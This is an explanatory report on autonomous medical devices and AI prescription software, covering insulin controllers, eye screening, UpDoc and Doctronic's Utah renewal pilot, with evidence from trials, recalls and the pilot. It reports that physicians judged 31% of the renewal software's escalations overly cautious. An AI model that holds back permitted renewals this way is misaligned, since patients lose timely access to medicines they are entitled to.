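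Developers more often measure how frequently doctors agree with a language model, as in Utah's trials of prescription renewals. Agreement is useful evidence when a doctor has already chosen an effective treatment and the software only has to apply known rules for continuing it. The main questions are then whether it follows those rules, notices exceptions and escalates them. Agreement is much weaker evidence when the software chooses between treatments, because a model that repeated doctors' mistakes would score higher than one that corrected them.

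A learned policy needs stronger evidence before it may act, because it is meant to depart from what doctors do. Its estimated benefit should persist under reasonable changes to the states, rewards and time steps, and enough past patients should have received the treatments it recommends. Developers can then run it silently on current patients, recording its choices without showing them to anyone, to find missing data and dangerous recommendations. Silent testing cannot show that patients would do better, which requires a randomised comparison with usual care. A language model that chooses treatments itself also needs such a comparison.

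The trial also has to give the software the same authority it will have in use. If a doctor has to approve each recommendation during the trial, the results reflect the doctor and the software together. The doctor may have stopped the worst errors, so a good result would not show that the software is safe when its orders take effect without approval.

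## Devices that already diagnose or treat without case-by-case approval

Long before language models, doctors accepted some devices that act without anyone approving each decision. The most familiar is the defibrillator, which gives an electric shock to stop a chaotic heart rhythm. The automated external defibrillators in airports and gyms read the heart's electrical signal through pads on the chest and determine whether a shock could help. On most models, a bystander must press a button to deliver the shock, but the button works only if the device has detected a rhythm that a shock can treat. An implanted defibrillator detects the rhythm and gives the shock by itself.

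The main argument for letting a defibrillator decide is that waiting for a doctor would take too long. Someone in ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, dies within minutes without a shock, and there is rarely a doctor nearby to read the heart's electrical signal. That signal also contains nearly all the information the decision requires. In 1997 the American Heart Association recommended that automated defibrillators detect more than 90% of cases of coarse ventricular fibrillation. It set a stricter standard for avoiding unnecessary shocks, which could harm the patient, recommending that the devices correctly withhold a shock from more than 99% of people with a normal rhythm.

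### How an insulin pump chooses a dose

Unlike a defibrillator, which acts in a rare emergency, an automated insulin pump treats the patient all day, and each dose affects later ones. Draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also covers closed-loop devices that manage fluids, ventilation and anaesthesia (Eglovitch, *FDA issues draft guidance on assessing physiologic closed-loop control devices*, 2022).

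Control-IQ is a widely used controller, the software that computes insulin doses. It runs on pumps from the American company Tandem Diabetes Care. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, and the pump delivers insulin as a slow background flow and as larger single doses. Every five minutes, the controller forecasts glucose half an hour ahead and adjusts delivery. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* (Breton and Kovatchev, 2021) gives its rules for normal daytime use.

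| Forecast glucose (milligrams per decilitre) | What the controller does |
|---|---|
| Below 70 | Stops background insulin |
| 70 to 112.5 | Reduces background insulin |
| 112.5 to 160 | Keeps the programmed background rate |
| Above 160 | Increases background insulin |
| Above 180 | Can also give a correction dose, at most once an hour |

Suppose the patient from the earlier example now also needs insulin at meals and has switched from evening injections to this pump. The programmed background rate is 0.8 units an hour, close to the previous 20 units a day. One unit lowers this patient's glucose by about 40 milligrams per decilitre. These figures are illustrative, but the calculation follows the published rules.

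1. At 3 pm the sensor reports a glucose of 190, and rising.
2. From recent readings and the insulin already delivered, the controller forecasts 210 at 3:30.
3. The forecast is above 180, so the controller calculates a correction that aims for 110. The full correction is (210 − 110) ÷ 40, or 2.5 units.
4. One unit from the lunchtime dose is still active. The controller subtracts it, leaving 1.5 units, and takes 60% of that, or 0.9 units.
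5. The pump delivers the 0.9 units without asking the patient.
6. At 3:05 the sensor reports 193 and the cycle starts again. The controller can still change the background rate, but it cannot give another automatic correction until 4 pm.

According to Cambridge University Hospitals' patient guidance, this pump gives an automatic correction only after background delivery has reached its maximum. *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*, a position statement by European and international diabetes societies, states that Control-IQ treats a dose as active for five hours and that users cannot change this setting.

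These limits matter because injected insulin takes time to work. At 3:05 the new dose has barely begun to act, so glucose still looks too high. If the forecast stayed at 210, a controller that did not account for active insulin and gave 60% of the full correction at each of the 12 readings in an hour would deliver 18 units, in theory enough to lower glucose by 720.

The pump also cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. If the patient goes for a run at 3:10, the controller can only give less from then on. Stopping the background flow withholds 0.8 units an hour, so offsetting the 0.9-unit correction would take more than an hour. The patient can eat sugar, but *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, an Italian expert statement, warns that Control-IQ does not recognise this as treatment for low glucose. It may respond to the resulting rise with more insulin.

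The controller decides on background insulin and corrections by itself, but it reacts too slowly to food, so the patient still has to count carbohydrates and request insulin for meals. Clinicians therefore call this a hybrid system.

### When the sensor stops or gives a wrong reading

A missing signal is the easier failure to handle, because the controller can detect it. After 20 minutes without sensor data, Control-IQ stops adjusting the dose and the pump returns to its programmed rate. This patient then receives 0.8 units an hour, as on an ordinary pump. Automation resumes when the signal returns.

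Other systems respond differently when sensor data are missing. The Omnipod 5, a tubeless pump from Insulet, gives no more than its preprogrammed background insulin after 20 minutes without data, according to FDA records reproduced by Innolitics. The iLet, from Beta Bionics, can continue dosing for up to 72 hours if the user enters finger-stick readings, according to a comparison by ADCES (2026), the American association of diabetes educators. Such gaps are common; in the iLet's main trial, sensor data were available for dosing only 90% of the time the device was in use.

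A wrong reading is more dangerous because the controller doses as if it were correct. Suppose the sensor reads 100 too high, so the forecast at 3 pm should have been 110 instead of 210. The controller still gives 0.9 units, enough to lower glucose by 36, to 74. The lunchtime insulin could then lower it further, and the controller might give another correction at 4 pm. One known cause of such errors is hydroxyurea, a drug for cancer and sickle cell anaemia, which can make one common sensor read falsely high, and the FDA summary for Control-IQ+, the current version, tells patients who take it not to use the system, according to Innolitics (2025).

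If the sensor reads 100 too low, the forecast is 110 when it should be 210. The controller reduces background insulin and gives no correction, and the patient's glucose keeps rising. In November 2025 the manufacturer Abbott recalled certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors that gave falsely low readings. By January 7, 2026 it had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. HealthDay reported that about 3 million sensors were affected and that none of the deaths occurred in the United States. These figures include people who chose their own doses, so they do not show how often an automated pump was involved.

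The patient is best placed to notice a wrong reading, because they may feel shaky, confused or very thirsty while the screen shows a normal number. The FDA advises checking with a finger-stick meter when readings do not match symptoms. But a sleeping patient may notice nothing, and some people with long-standing diabetes no longer feel the symptoms of low blood sugar. The sensor's alarms rely on the same wrong reading, so they may not sound. A clinician who reviews the records a week later will also see normal readings unless someone took a separate blood test.

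### Trials of automated insulin delivery

Most trials measure HbA1c, the share of a blood protein with glucose attached, which reflects average glucose over about three months. A common goal is below 7%. The pumps in these trials dosed without case-by-case approval, as they do in ordinary use.

| System and patients | People | Comparison | Length | Difference in HbA1c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control-IQ, type 1 diabetes, aged 14 and over | 168 | Pump and glucose sensor without Control-IQ | 6 months | 0.3 points lower |
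| iLet bionic pancreas, type 1 diabetes, aged 6 and over | 326 | Usual insulin with a glucose sensor | 13 weeks | 0.5 points lower |
| Control-IQ+, type 2 diabetes, adults | 319 | Usual insulin with a glucose sensor | 13 weeks | 0.6 points lower |

In type 1 diabetes the body makes little or no insulin. In the first Control-IQ trial, patients using the system spent 11 percentage points more of their time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL than the comparison group, and slightly less time below 70. Both improvements matter because simply giving more insulin would lower HbA1c but cause more episodes of low glucose. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, a meta-analysis, pooled seven randomised trials and found a similar effect, with HbA1c 0.38 points lower.

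The iLet takes more decisions away from the patient. It needs only body weight to start, and instead of counting carbohydrates, the user says whether each meal is the usual size, larger or smaller. The user cannot change a dose. *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022) reported that HbA1c fell from 7.9% to 7.3% among the 219 people who used the iLet. It stayed at 7.7% among the 107 who continued their usual care, 30% of whom already had another automated system.

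The safety results are less certain. Severe low glucose, requiring someone else's help, occurred 17.7 times per 100 person-years with the iLet and 10.8 times with usual care. The difference was not statistically significant, but there were only about ten events with the iLet and three with usual care over 13 weeks, and a real increase could easily go undetected in a trial of this size. People using the iLet also needed more support, with 24% making at least one unscheduled visit, compared with 8% of those receiving usual care.

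The 2025 trial in type 2 diabetes compared 215 people on Control-IQ+ with 104 who kept their existing injections or pump. HbA1c fell from 8.2% to 7.3% with Control-IQ+ and from 8.1% to 7.7% without it, according to Innolitics. Time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose by 14 percentage points with Control-IQ+ and by one point without it. One episode of severe hypoglycemia occurred, and its connection to the device was unclear. Tandem ran the trial, according to ACP's *In insulin-treated T2D, automated insulin delivery reduced HbA1c without increasing hypoglycemic events* (2025).

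The comparison group's 0.4-point fall happened without automation. Everyone in the trial had a glucose sensor, and people often look after themselves better when researchers are watching. The Omnipod 5 was the first automated system that the FDA cleared for type 2 diabetes, and the FDA relied on a 13-week study of 289 people that had no comparison group. HbA1c fell by 0.8 percentage points, according to Healio's *Automated insulin delivery lowers HbA1c, improves time in range* (2025), but some of that fall might have happened without the pump.

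*Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) also found a benefit, in a larger pool of evidence. Across ten randomised trials with 786 participants in total, automation added about five hours a day in the normal glucose range. The trials averaged only 79 people each, so they are better evidence about glucose control than about rare harms.

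Breton and Kovatchev followed 9,451 Control-IQ users for a year of ordinary use. The typical user had automated insulin dosing on 94% of the time, and the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 63.6% to 73.6%. The study had no comparison group and included only people who had used the system for 12 months, so it left out anyone who stopped earlier. Both researchers worked at the University of Virginia, which developed the algorithm.

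### Faults that appeared after approval

A fault that affects one user in several thousand is unlikely to appear in a trial of 300 people. In February 2025 Tandem found that new pump software could misjudge glucose trends across a gap in sensor data if the reading before or after the gap was above 255. The pump could then give too much or too little insulin. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) lists 85 affected units of one model. Tandem phoned the customers and told them to turn off automation immediately, but said they could keep using the pump at its programmed rate.

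Later that year, another software defect that could trigger an unexpected automatic correction led to a recall of 122,958 units, according to RegDataLab (2025), which republishes FDA records. The FDA put this recall in a less serious class. Because a company can update thousands of pumps quickly, a faulty update can reach all of them just as fast.

The most recent recall involves a safety feature of Tandem Mobi pumps, which stop delivering insulin when they detect a blockage. Some pumps detected blockages that did not exist, and delivery remained off until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted it. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by October 28, 2026, according to Newsroom America (2026). Calculating an injury rate would require the number of pumps in use.

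An insulin pump can protect a patient from an overdose by stopping, but this is safe only for a short time, because someone with type 1 diabetes can become seriously ill within hours without insulin. The pump's alarm is meant to get someone to step in before then, but people do not always respond in time. In 2024 a faulty phone app drained the batteries of some Tandem pumps. The pumps gave low-power warnings, but at least 224 people still reported complications, according to Popular Science's *FDA issues recall for diabetes app after over 200 reported injuries*.

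These cases show that the devices depend on an attentive user, even when no clinician approves the doses. A journal commentary that ACP summarises made the same point about type 2 diabetes, warning that patients would have to troubleshoot the technology. The cases do not outweigh the trial results, which show better glucose control on average.

### Autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Treatment can often prevent blindness, but the damage may cause no symptoms until it is advanced. Guidelines therefore recommend regular eye exams, which many patients miss.

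In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first system to screen for diabetic retinopathy without a doctor interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph both eyes, and the software checks the image quality and prompts them to retake inadequate images. If the images remain inadequate, it gives no result and a specialist needs to examine the patient. With adequate images, it refers the patient to an eye specialist if it detects more than mild disease, and otherwise recommends another screening in 12 months.

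In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested autonomous diagnostic software on 900 people at ten primary care sites. They compared its results with those of experts at a separate reading centre, who graded wider photographs and retinal scans of the same patients' eyes and so had more information than the software. The software detected 87.2% of people with the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without it (its specificity).

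Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have more than mild disease. At those rates, the software refers 87 of them and misses 13. It also refers 84 of the other 900 patients, so nearly half of the referrals are false alarms. A specialist will examine those 84 patients and correct the error, but the 13 missed patients are not due to be examined again for a year.

Accuracy can differ in routine use. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant et al., 2025) evaluated a different system, from Google, after its introduction at 45 sites. Ophthalmologists regraded photographs from a random sample of 4,537 patients. For the most severe forms of the disease, the system's sensitivity was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 2018 results, because severe disease is easier to detect. They also exclude the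 13% of sampled patients who had no photograph of adequate quality.

The benefit for patients also depends on whether they get follow-up care after the result. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial among 164 young people with diabetes, published as *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*. Everyone offered the AI examination during a diabetes appointment was screened, compared with 22% of those told to see an eye specialist. Of the 25 patients with an abnormal AI result, 16 then went to a specialist as the software recommended, and nine did not.

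### The conditions for acceptance, applied to prescription renewals

These devices have several features in common that made it reasonable to let them act. The table compares them with software that renews prescriptions.

| | Defibrillator | Insulin controller | Eye screening | Prescription renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | Shock or no shock | Dose of one drug | Refer or rescreen for one disease | Renew or not, but for many drugs |
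| Measurable target | Heart rhythm | Glucose level | Expert grading of the retina | Different for each drug, and sometimes none |
| Rapid feedback | Seconds | Five minutes | Weeks after a referral, up to a year after a clear result | Often weeks or months |
| Hard limits | No shock without a treatable rhythm | Active insulin and hourly limit on corrections | No result from poor images | Possible, through lists of drugs and quantities |
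| Safe fallback | Chest compressions by a bystander | Programmed insulin rate, if the pump works | Examination by a specialist | A clinician, if one responds in time |

Eye screening shows that a device can be acceptable without rapid feedback. The screening device starts no treatment, and researchers could measure its errors in advance against a better examination. An insulin controller makes more consequential decisions, but it gives insulin in small doses and can adjust the next one. A prescription renewal has neither of these protections, because one decision can supply 90 days of tablets, a period in which an insulin controller would run about 26,000 cycles.

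Good results in renewing a cholesterol drug would also not establish that renewing a blood thinner is safe, though both renewals may use the same form. The FDA has required evidence for insulin controllers one group of patients at a time. Control-IQ's clearance for type 2 diabetes followed a new trial, although the algorithm had not changed. According to Innolitics' *Control-IQ+ technology*, a 2026 clearance that added pregnant women with type 1 diabetes followed a trial of 91 women, again without a change to the software. The dangers of renewing a cholesterol drug and a blood thinner differ at least as much as the dangers for two groups of insulin users.

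The largest gap is the lack of a measurable target. Utah's trials measure whether physicians agree with the software, but agreement does not show whether patients stay well. For example, a patient's kidneys may have deteriorated since the last blood test, making the old dose too high. The software and the reviewing physician, both relying on that test, can wrongly approve the renewal, just as a faulty sensor can mislead both an insulin controller and a clinician.

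Hard limits are easier to supply. A prescription renewal system can refuse dose increases, early requests and drugs outside an approved list. Developers can also keep a complete log. In its *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022), the FDA requires insulin controllers to record their commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. It also requires training for users and clinicians, and evidence that treatment stays safe when communication fails.

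The fallback needs more care, because refusing a renewal can also harm the patient. Suddenly stopping a beta-blocker, a common heart drug, can cause chest pain or a heart attack. If the software escalates the request on Friday and no clinician reads it until Tuesday, the patient may run out, much as a pump user can be left without insulin after a false alarm. A safer design could authorise a few days' supply while the patient waits, unless the drug itself is the likely problem.

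Developers could close part of the feedback gap by requiring a recent measurement before each renewal, such as a home blood pressure reading or a kidney test. This would work less well for the psychiatric medicines in Legion's agreement with Utah, because the software has to rely largely on what patients report about their mood and side effects, and a patient who is becoming unwell may not report them accurately.

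## Language-model systems that adjust or renew prescriptions

Two systems in the United States now use language models to talk with patients about medicines they already take. UpDoc tells people with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to inject, and Doctronic renews prescriptions in Utah. With UpDoc, a clinician chooses the rule for changing the dose and conventional software applies it, so the language model only handles the conversation. Doctronic's AI also judges whether the patient should keep taking the drug.

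### UpDoc's dosing rule

The FDA cleared UpDoc in December 2025, and the company announced the clearance in June 2026. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a clinician uses a web portal to set the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting the dose and the glucose targets. The clinician also sets the patient's instructions for handling non-emergency high or low glucose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and injections to a phone app by voice or text, and a glucose meter or sensor can also send readings directly.

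The dose calculation is deterministic, so the same readings and plan always produce the same dose. Suppose the doctor of the earlier patient, who injects 20 units every evening, sets a maximum of 40 units and a morning target of 80 to 130 milligrams per decilitre. The rule adds two units when the average of three morning readings is above the target, and subtracts four after any reading below 70. These settings are illustrative.

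1. The patient tells the app that this morning's reading was 165. The previous two were 172 and 158.
2. The language model turns the spoken words into the number 165 and asks about symptoms and missed injections.
3. The dosing software calculates an average of 165. This is above 130, so it adds two units, and the new dose of 22 is below the maximum.
4. The app tells the patient to inject 22 units tonight.

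The language model does not calculate the dose, but it can still cause a wrong one. Suppose the three readings were 115, 120 and 125, which average 120 and call for no change. If the model records a spoken "one fifteen" as 150, the average becomes 132 and the software adds two units that the patient does not need. The model might also fail to recognise "I felt a bit off last night" as a possible sign of low glucose. The clinician's settings limit the harm, because one misheard reading changes the dose by only a few units and no error can raise it above 40 units. A meter that sends its readings automatically avoids the risk of mishearing them.

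Like the d-Nav insulin adviser, UpDoc changes doses without a clinician reviewing each change before it is carried out. The clinician has in effect approved in advance a range of doses and the rule for moving between them.

The FDA cleared UpDoc through the 510(k) process, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, in this case d-Nav. The FDA listed clinical studies as "not applicable" and relied on software documentation and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely. Its summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but not a language model, and gives no error rate for turning patients' words into readings and symptoms. The clearance is therefore better evidence about the dosing software than about the conversational part.

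The FDA also agreed in advance to changes that the company can make without a new clearance. UpDoc may change how many readings are averaged, raise the highest dose that clinicians can configure, and add languages such as Spanish and Mandarin. It may also add mealtime dosing based on carbohydrate counts. This is a bigger change because mealtime insulin acts quickly and patients often misjudge what they eat. Every change must keep the dosing deterministic and pass all the company's automated tests.

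### The Stanford trial

Ashwin Nayak and colleagues at Stanford tested a forerunner of this design in a randomised trial published in 2023. They recruited 32 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed to start or adjust once-daily insulin. For eight weeks, half reported their blood sugar readings to a voice assistant on a smart speaker, which gave them new doses under a plan their clinicians had set. The other half had usual care.

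| | Voice assistant (16 people) | Usual care (16 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to reach the optimal dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| People who reached their glucose goal | 13 | 4 |
| Average change in fasting glucose (milligrams per decilitre) | Fell by 46 | Rose by 23 |
| Adherence to insulin | 83% | 50% |

These differences are large, probably because usual care depends on someone at the clinic finding time to review the readings and contact the patient, whereas the voice assistant could adjust the dose every few days. Daily conversations may also have reminded people to take their insulin.

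The trial was too small to provide much evidence about safety. If a serious problem affected one user in ten, there would still be nearly a one in five chance that none of 16 people had it. The trial took place in 2021 and 2022, before today's language models were in wide use. It supports frequent dose changes under a clinician's rule, but it did not test how reliably a modern language model collects the information used in that rule.

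### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Doctronic's pilot began in January 2026 under a regulatory mitigation agreement, a Utah contract that suspends specific state rules for a company during a supervised trial. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The software can renew about 190 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, including contraceptives, blood thinners and treatments for high blood pressure and depression. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

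The Utah Department of Commerce published the contract, which sets out the process. For example, a patient may have run out of refills for lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug.

1. The patient opens a free account. The company has to tell them that they are dealing with generative AI, how it will use their data and how to complain to the state.
2. An identity service such as CLEAR or ID.me confirms who the patient is, which prevents people from collecting extra supplies through several accounts.
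3. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks the name against the patient's identity.
4. The software queries Surescripts, a network that carries prescription records, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, it escalates the case to a clinician licensed in Utah.
5. The software asks what the drug is for, whether it is working and whether the patient has side effects, new symptoms or allergies. It also asks about other medicines, recent illness and any blood tests that were due.
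6. The software applies clinical guidelines to the answers and decides whether a renewal is appropriate. If the case is complex, unsafe or outside the guidelines, it escalates to a physician.
7. If it approves the renewal, it sends the prescription to the patient's pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI system. During the first phase, a physician has to approve it before it goes.

The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and a pharmacist who has doubts can refer the prescription back to a physician. But if the software cannot match the photograph to the patient in step 3, it only offers an email address for technical support. A patient with a smudged label and two tablets left would have to get the drug another way.

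The first four steps mostly compare one record with another, so errors in them are fairly easy to find. The fifth and sixth steps are harder to check because the software has to decide which questions matter and whether the answers are good enough. An engineer can check UpDoc's dose by recalculating it from the recorded readings, but there is no formula for deciding whether lisinopril is still suitable for a particular patient.

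Lisinopril can also affect the kidneys and raise potassium, so doctors usually want a recent blood test as well as a blood pressure reading. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that the software, unlike a pharmacist, cannot measure the patient's blood pressure. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, argues that a refill request may be an important chance to notice that a condition is getting worse.

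Doctronic also uses a language model to review every conversation automatically. The review may catch a skipped question or a contradiction, but it adds no information about the patient. If the patient does not mention a recent hospital stay, the reviewing model has no more evidence of it than the first model did.

### The three phases of review

Each of the contract's three phases of review also adds new measures.

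| Phase | Patients | Physician review | New measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Approval rate, agreement with physicians, successful transmission |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | Requests by patients and pharmacists for a physician |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Patient satisfaction, time to renewal |

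Under the contract, physician review covers 250 patients in total. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, gives the same figure. Fortune (2026) and Medical Economics (2026) instead reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class.

The difference matters for riskier drugs. The contract lists at least nine drug classes, so reviewing 250 renewals in each would mean at least 2,250 checks before any prescription went out unreviewed. Under the contract's count of 250 across all classes, if 2% of patients asked for a blood thinner, physicians would check about five of those requests before the software could renew blood thinners by itself.

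Accounts also differ on how many cases are reviewed in phase two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of them, but the contract requires physicians to review every decision. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes clinician review soon after each prescription, which supports the contract's version. The contract's terms apply unless the state amends them in writing.

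About seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one, according to Fierce Healthcare. The contract, signed in October 2025, ran for 12 months and could be extended once by up to 12 more. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic among the state's pilots on October 9, 2026.

The Utah Department of Commerce requires Doctronic to reach 250 patients and show consistent safety before starting phase two. Doctronic's contract sets no numerical pass mark for safety, whereas Legion's requires more than 98% agreement in its first phase.

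### Results from the first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician reviewer agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician then reviewed the case. Either the first or the second physician endorsed 97% of the recommended renewals.

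The software escalated the remaining 28% of cases. Physicians considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The results per 100 requests are roughly as follows:

| Software's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Only the second physician agreed | 4 |
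| Renew | Neither physician agreed | 2 |
| Escalate | Appropriate | 19 |
| Escalate | Overly cautious | 9 |

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give its size. Since the pilot was still in phase one two months later, the results probably cover fewer than 250 patients, though some patients renewed more than one drug. If there were 200 requests, the software would have recommended 144 renewals, and the 95% confidence interval around the 91% agreement rate would run from about 85% to 95%. A sample of that size could easily miss a dangerous error that occurs once in 500 renewals.

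The 97% figure needs particular care because the second physician saw only the cases in which the first had not agreed with the software. If A is the share of renewals that the first physician endorsed, and r is the share of the disputed ones that the second endorsed, then

total endorsed = A + (1 − A) × r.

Since r cannot be negative, the second review cannot lower the total. A was 91% and the total was 97%, so the second physicians sided with the software in about two thirds of the disputed cases. Deciding each disputed case by coin toss would have raised the total to about 95.5%.

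A fair second review would also include renewals that the first physician had approved. If the second physicians had reviewed those and objected to 5% of them, both physicians would have supported only about 86% of the software's recommendations. The 91% figure is therefore the better summary of how often a physician agreed with the software, and it is below the threshold Legion has to meet.

Doctors often differ about whether a patient needs another blood test, so a reviewer's disagreement with the software does not mean that the software was wrong. The State of Utah's presentation to the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, reports that reviewers agreed with the software as often as with each other. This would be encouraging if pairs of physicians had independently judged the same cases, including ones that seemed routine. The second reviews in the five-month results covered only disputed cases,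 so they cannot establish the claim.

Doctronic employed or contracted the reviewing physicians, which gave them a possible reason to be lenient. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could miss the same problems as the software. Independent physicians would have the same difficulty unless they could call the patient or read other medical records.

The five-month figures come from the company's own reviewers. The State of Utah says it has started an independent evaluation and plans to have a third party check the reported data. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reported the announcement of outside evaluators in October.

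According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, neither the company nor the public reported a serious safety incident in the first three months. Doctronic rated the risk in cases of disagreement as minor to moderate at most. An outside security test found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit, but the office judged that the pilot's safeguards greatly reduced the risk to ordinary patients. Physicians had to authorise every prescription during this period, so these findings do not show how safe the software would be without their approval.

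The state welcomed overcaution in a new system's escalations to physicians and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the software to approve more requests. This would spare some patients a delay, but the software would probably approve some cases that physicians wanted to see. The cautious version's agreement rate would not apply to the retuned version, so physicians would need to review the retuned version's approvals before it acted alone.

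### The 99.2% match on treatment plans

Doctronic's application to Utah cited an earlier study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits, and their treatment plans aligned in 99.2%. Oskowitz and his co-founder, Matt Pavelle, conducted the study with other researchers, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026).

The 99.2% figure is a poor guide to renewals because it was measured on a different task. In an urgent-care visit, the clinician usually has to choose a plan for a new complaint, such as a sore throat. A renewal involves a drug that another clinician chose months or years earlier, and the reviewer has to check whether anything has changed to make it unsuitable. Success with urgent-care visits does not show that the software will notice declining kidney function in someone who feels well.

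Treatment plans aligned in 99.2% of visits but leading diagnoses matched in only 81%, so in at least 18% of visits the plans aligned despite different leading diagnoses. This is plausible in urgent care, where rest, fluids and a painkiller suit many minor illnesses. A matching plan is therefore weak evidence that the software diagnosed the patient correctly.

Neither figure measures patient outcomes. The pilot's results are more relevant to renewals, and physicians in the pilot agreed with the software less often than the urgent-care study might have led the state to expect.

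### Access to full medical records

Much of the dispute over the pilot concerns which patient data the software can access. Surescripts can show which drugs a patient has received and when, but a full medical record also contains test results, blood pressure readings, diagnoses, allergies and notes from hospital stays. Critics wanted Doctronic to obtain full records before renewing a prescription. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) also pressed for changes to the pilot, and objected that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards.

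In May 2026 the state considered three options, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes.

| Option | What Doctronic would have to do |
|---|---|
| A: hard requirement | Obtain the patient's record, or hold a free telehealth appointment, before renewing |
| B: soft requirement | Recommend one of these on the first or second visit, and record the reason if the patient declines |
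| C: no change | Continue under the existing terms |

The office recommended option B. Its main argument was that doctors and pharmacists often renew drugs without a full record. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of refill requests after a brief look at each. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose earlier records they do not have, and a Utah pharmacist can supply an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records. The office reasoned that a strict rule would hold the AI to a higher standard than these services meet.

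It also conceded the main weakness of the comparison, which is that emergency doctors can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know them. A text conversation offers neither advantage, and old test results and changes over time matter most in long-term treatment. A pharmacist's emergency refill is also a stopgap, while Doctronic can supply 90 days of tablets.

The office worried that option A would exclude people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. But those patients could have had a free telehealth appointment instead, so option A would have excluded only people who could not or would not do either, probably a much smaller group. The appointment would have cost Doctronic money and taken some of the patient's time, but it would also have given a clinician a chance to ask questions the software had missed.

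The office also argued that records would add little because the pilot had already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The drug list does not fully support this. In its own memo, the office noted that kidney tests are relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, and proposed blood tests for several other drugs that remained on it.

For these and other higher-risk drugs, the office proposed separate rules:

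- Doctronic would stop renewing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug.
- For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and for clopidogrel, which stops platelets from clumping, the software would ask about bleeding, recent or planned procedures and other medicines. Any worrying answer would go to a physician. The first renewal would last 30 days, and the patient would need current test results on file and a physician visit at about 90 days.
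- The software could not renew short courses of steroids. Patients taking prednisone long term would see a physician by day 60 and every three months after that.
- Patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90.

These rules are stronger than option B because the patient cannot simply decline them. They also require the extra work where a missing result is most dangerous, so a patient renewing an allergy tablet would not need a kidney test. The state's presentation to the medical board reports that the pilot now has better requirements for records and continuity of care, and that one drug is no longer on the list.

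### Why patients stop taking medicines

Supporters of the pilot expect easier renewals to help people keep taking their medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable spending. If faster renewals prevented even a small share of those deaths, the benefit could justify some risk from wrong decisions.

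But an expired prescription is only one reason people miss doses. Others forget, dislike the side effects, cannot afford the drug or stop because they feel well. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription, and he included cost among the difficulties. Renewals could prevent far fewer deaths than 30% of the estimate, which would be about 37,500 a year, because a renewal does not make a drug cheaper. An association between missed doses and deaths also does not show that missed doses caused all the deaths, since people who take medicines regularly may also look after their health in other ways.

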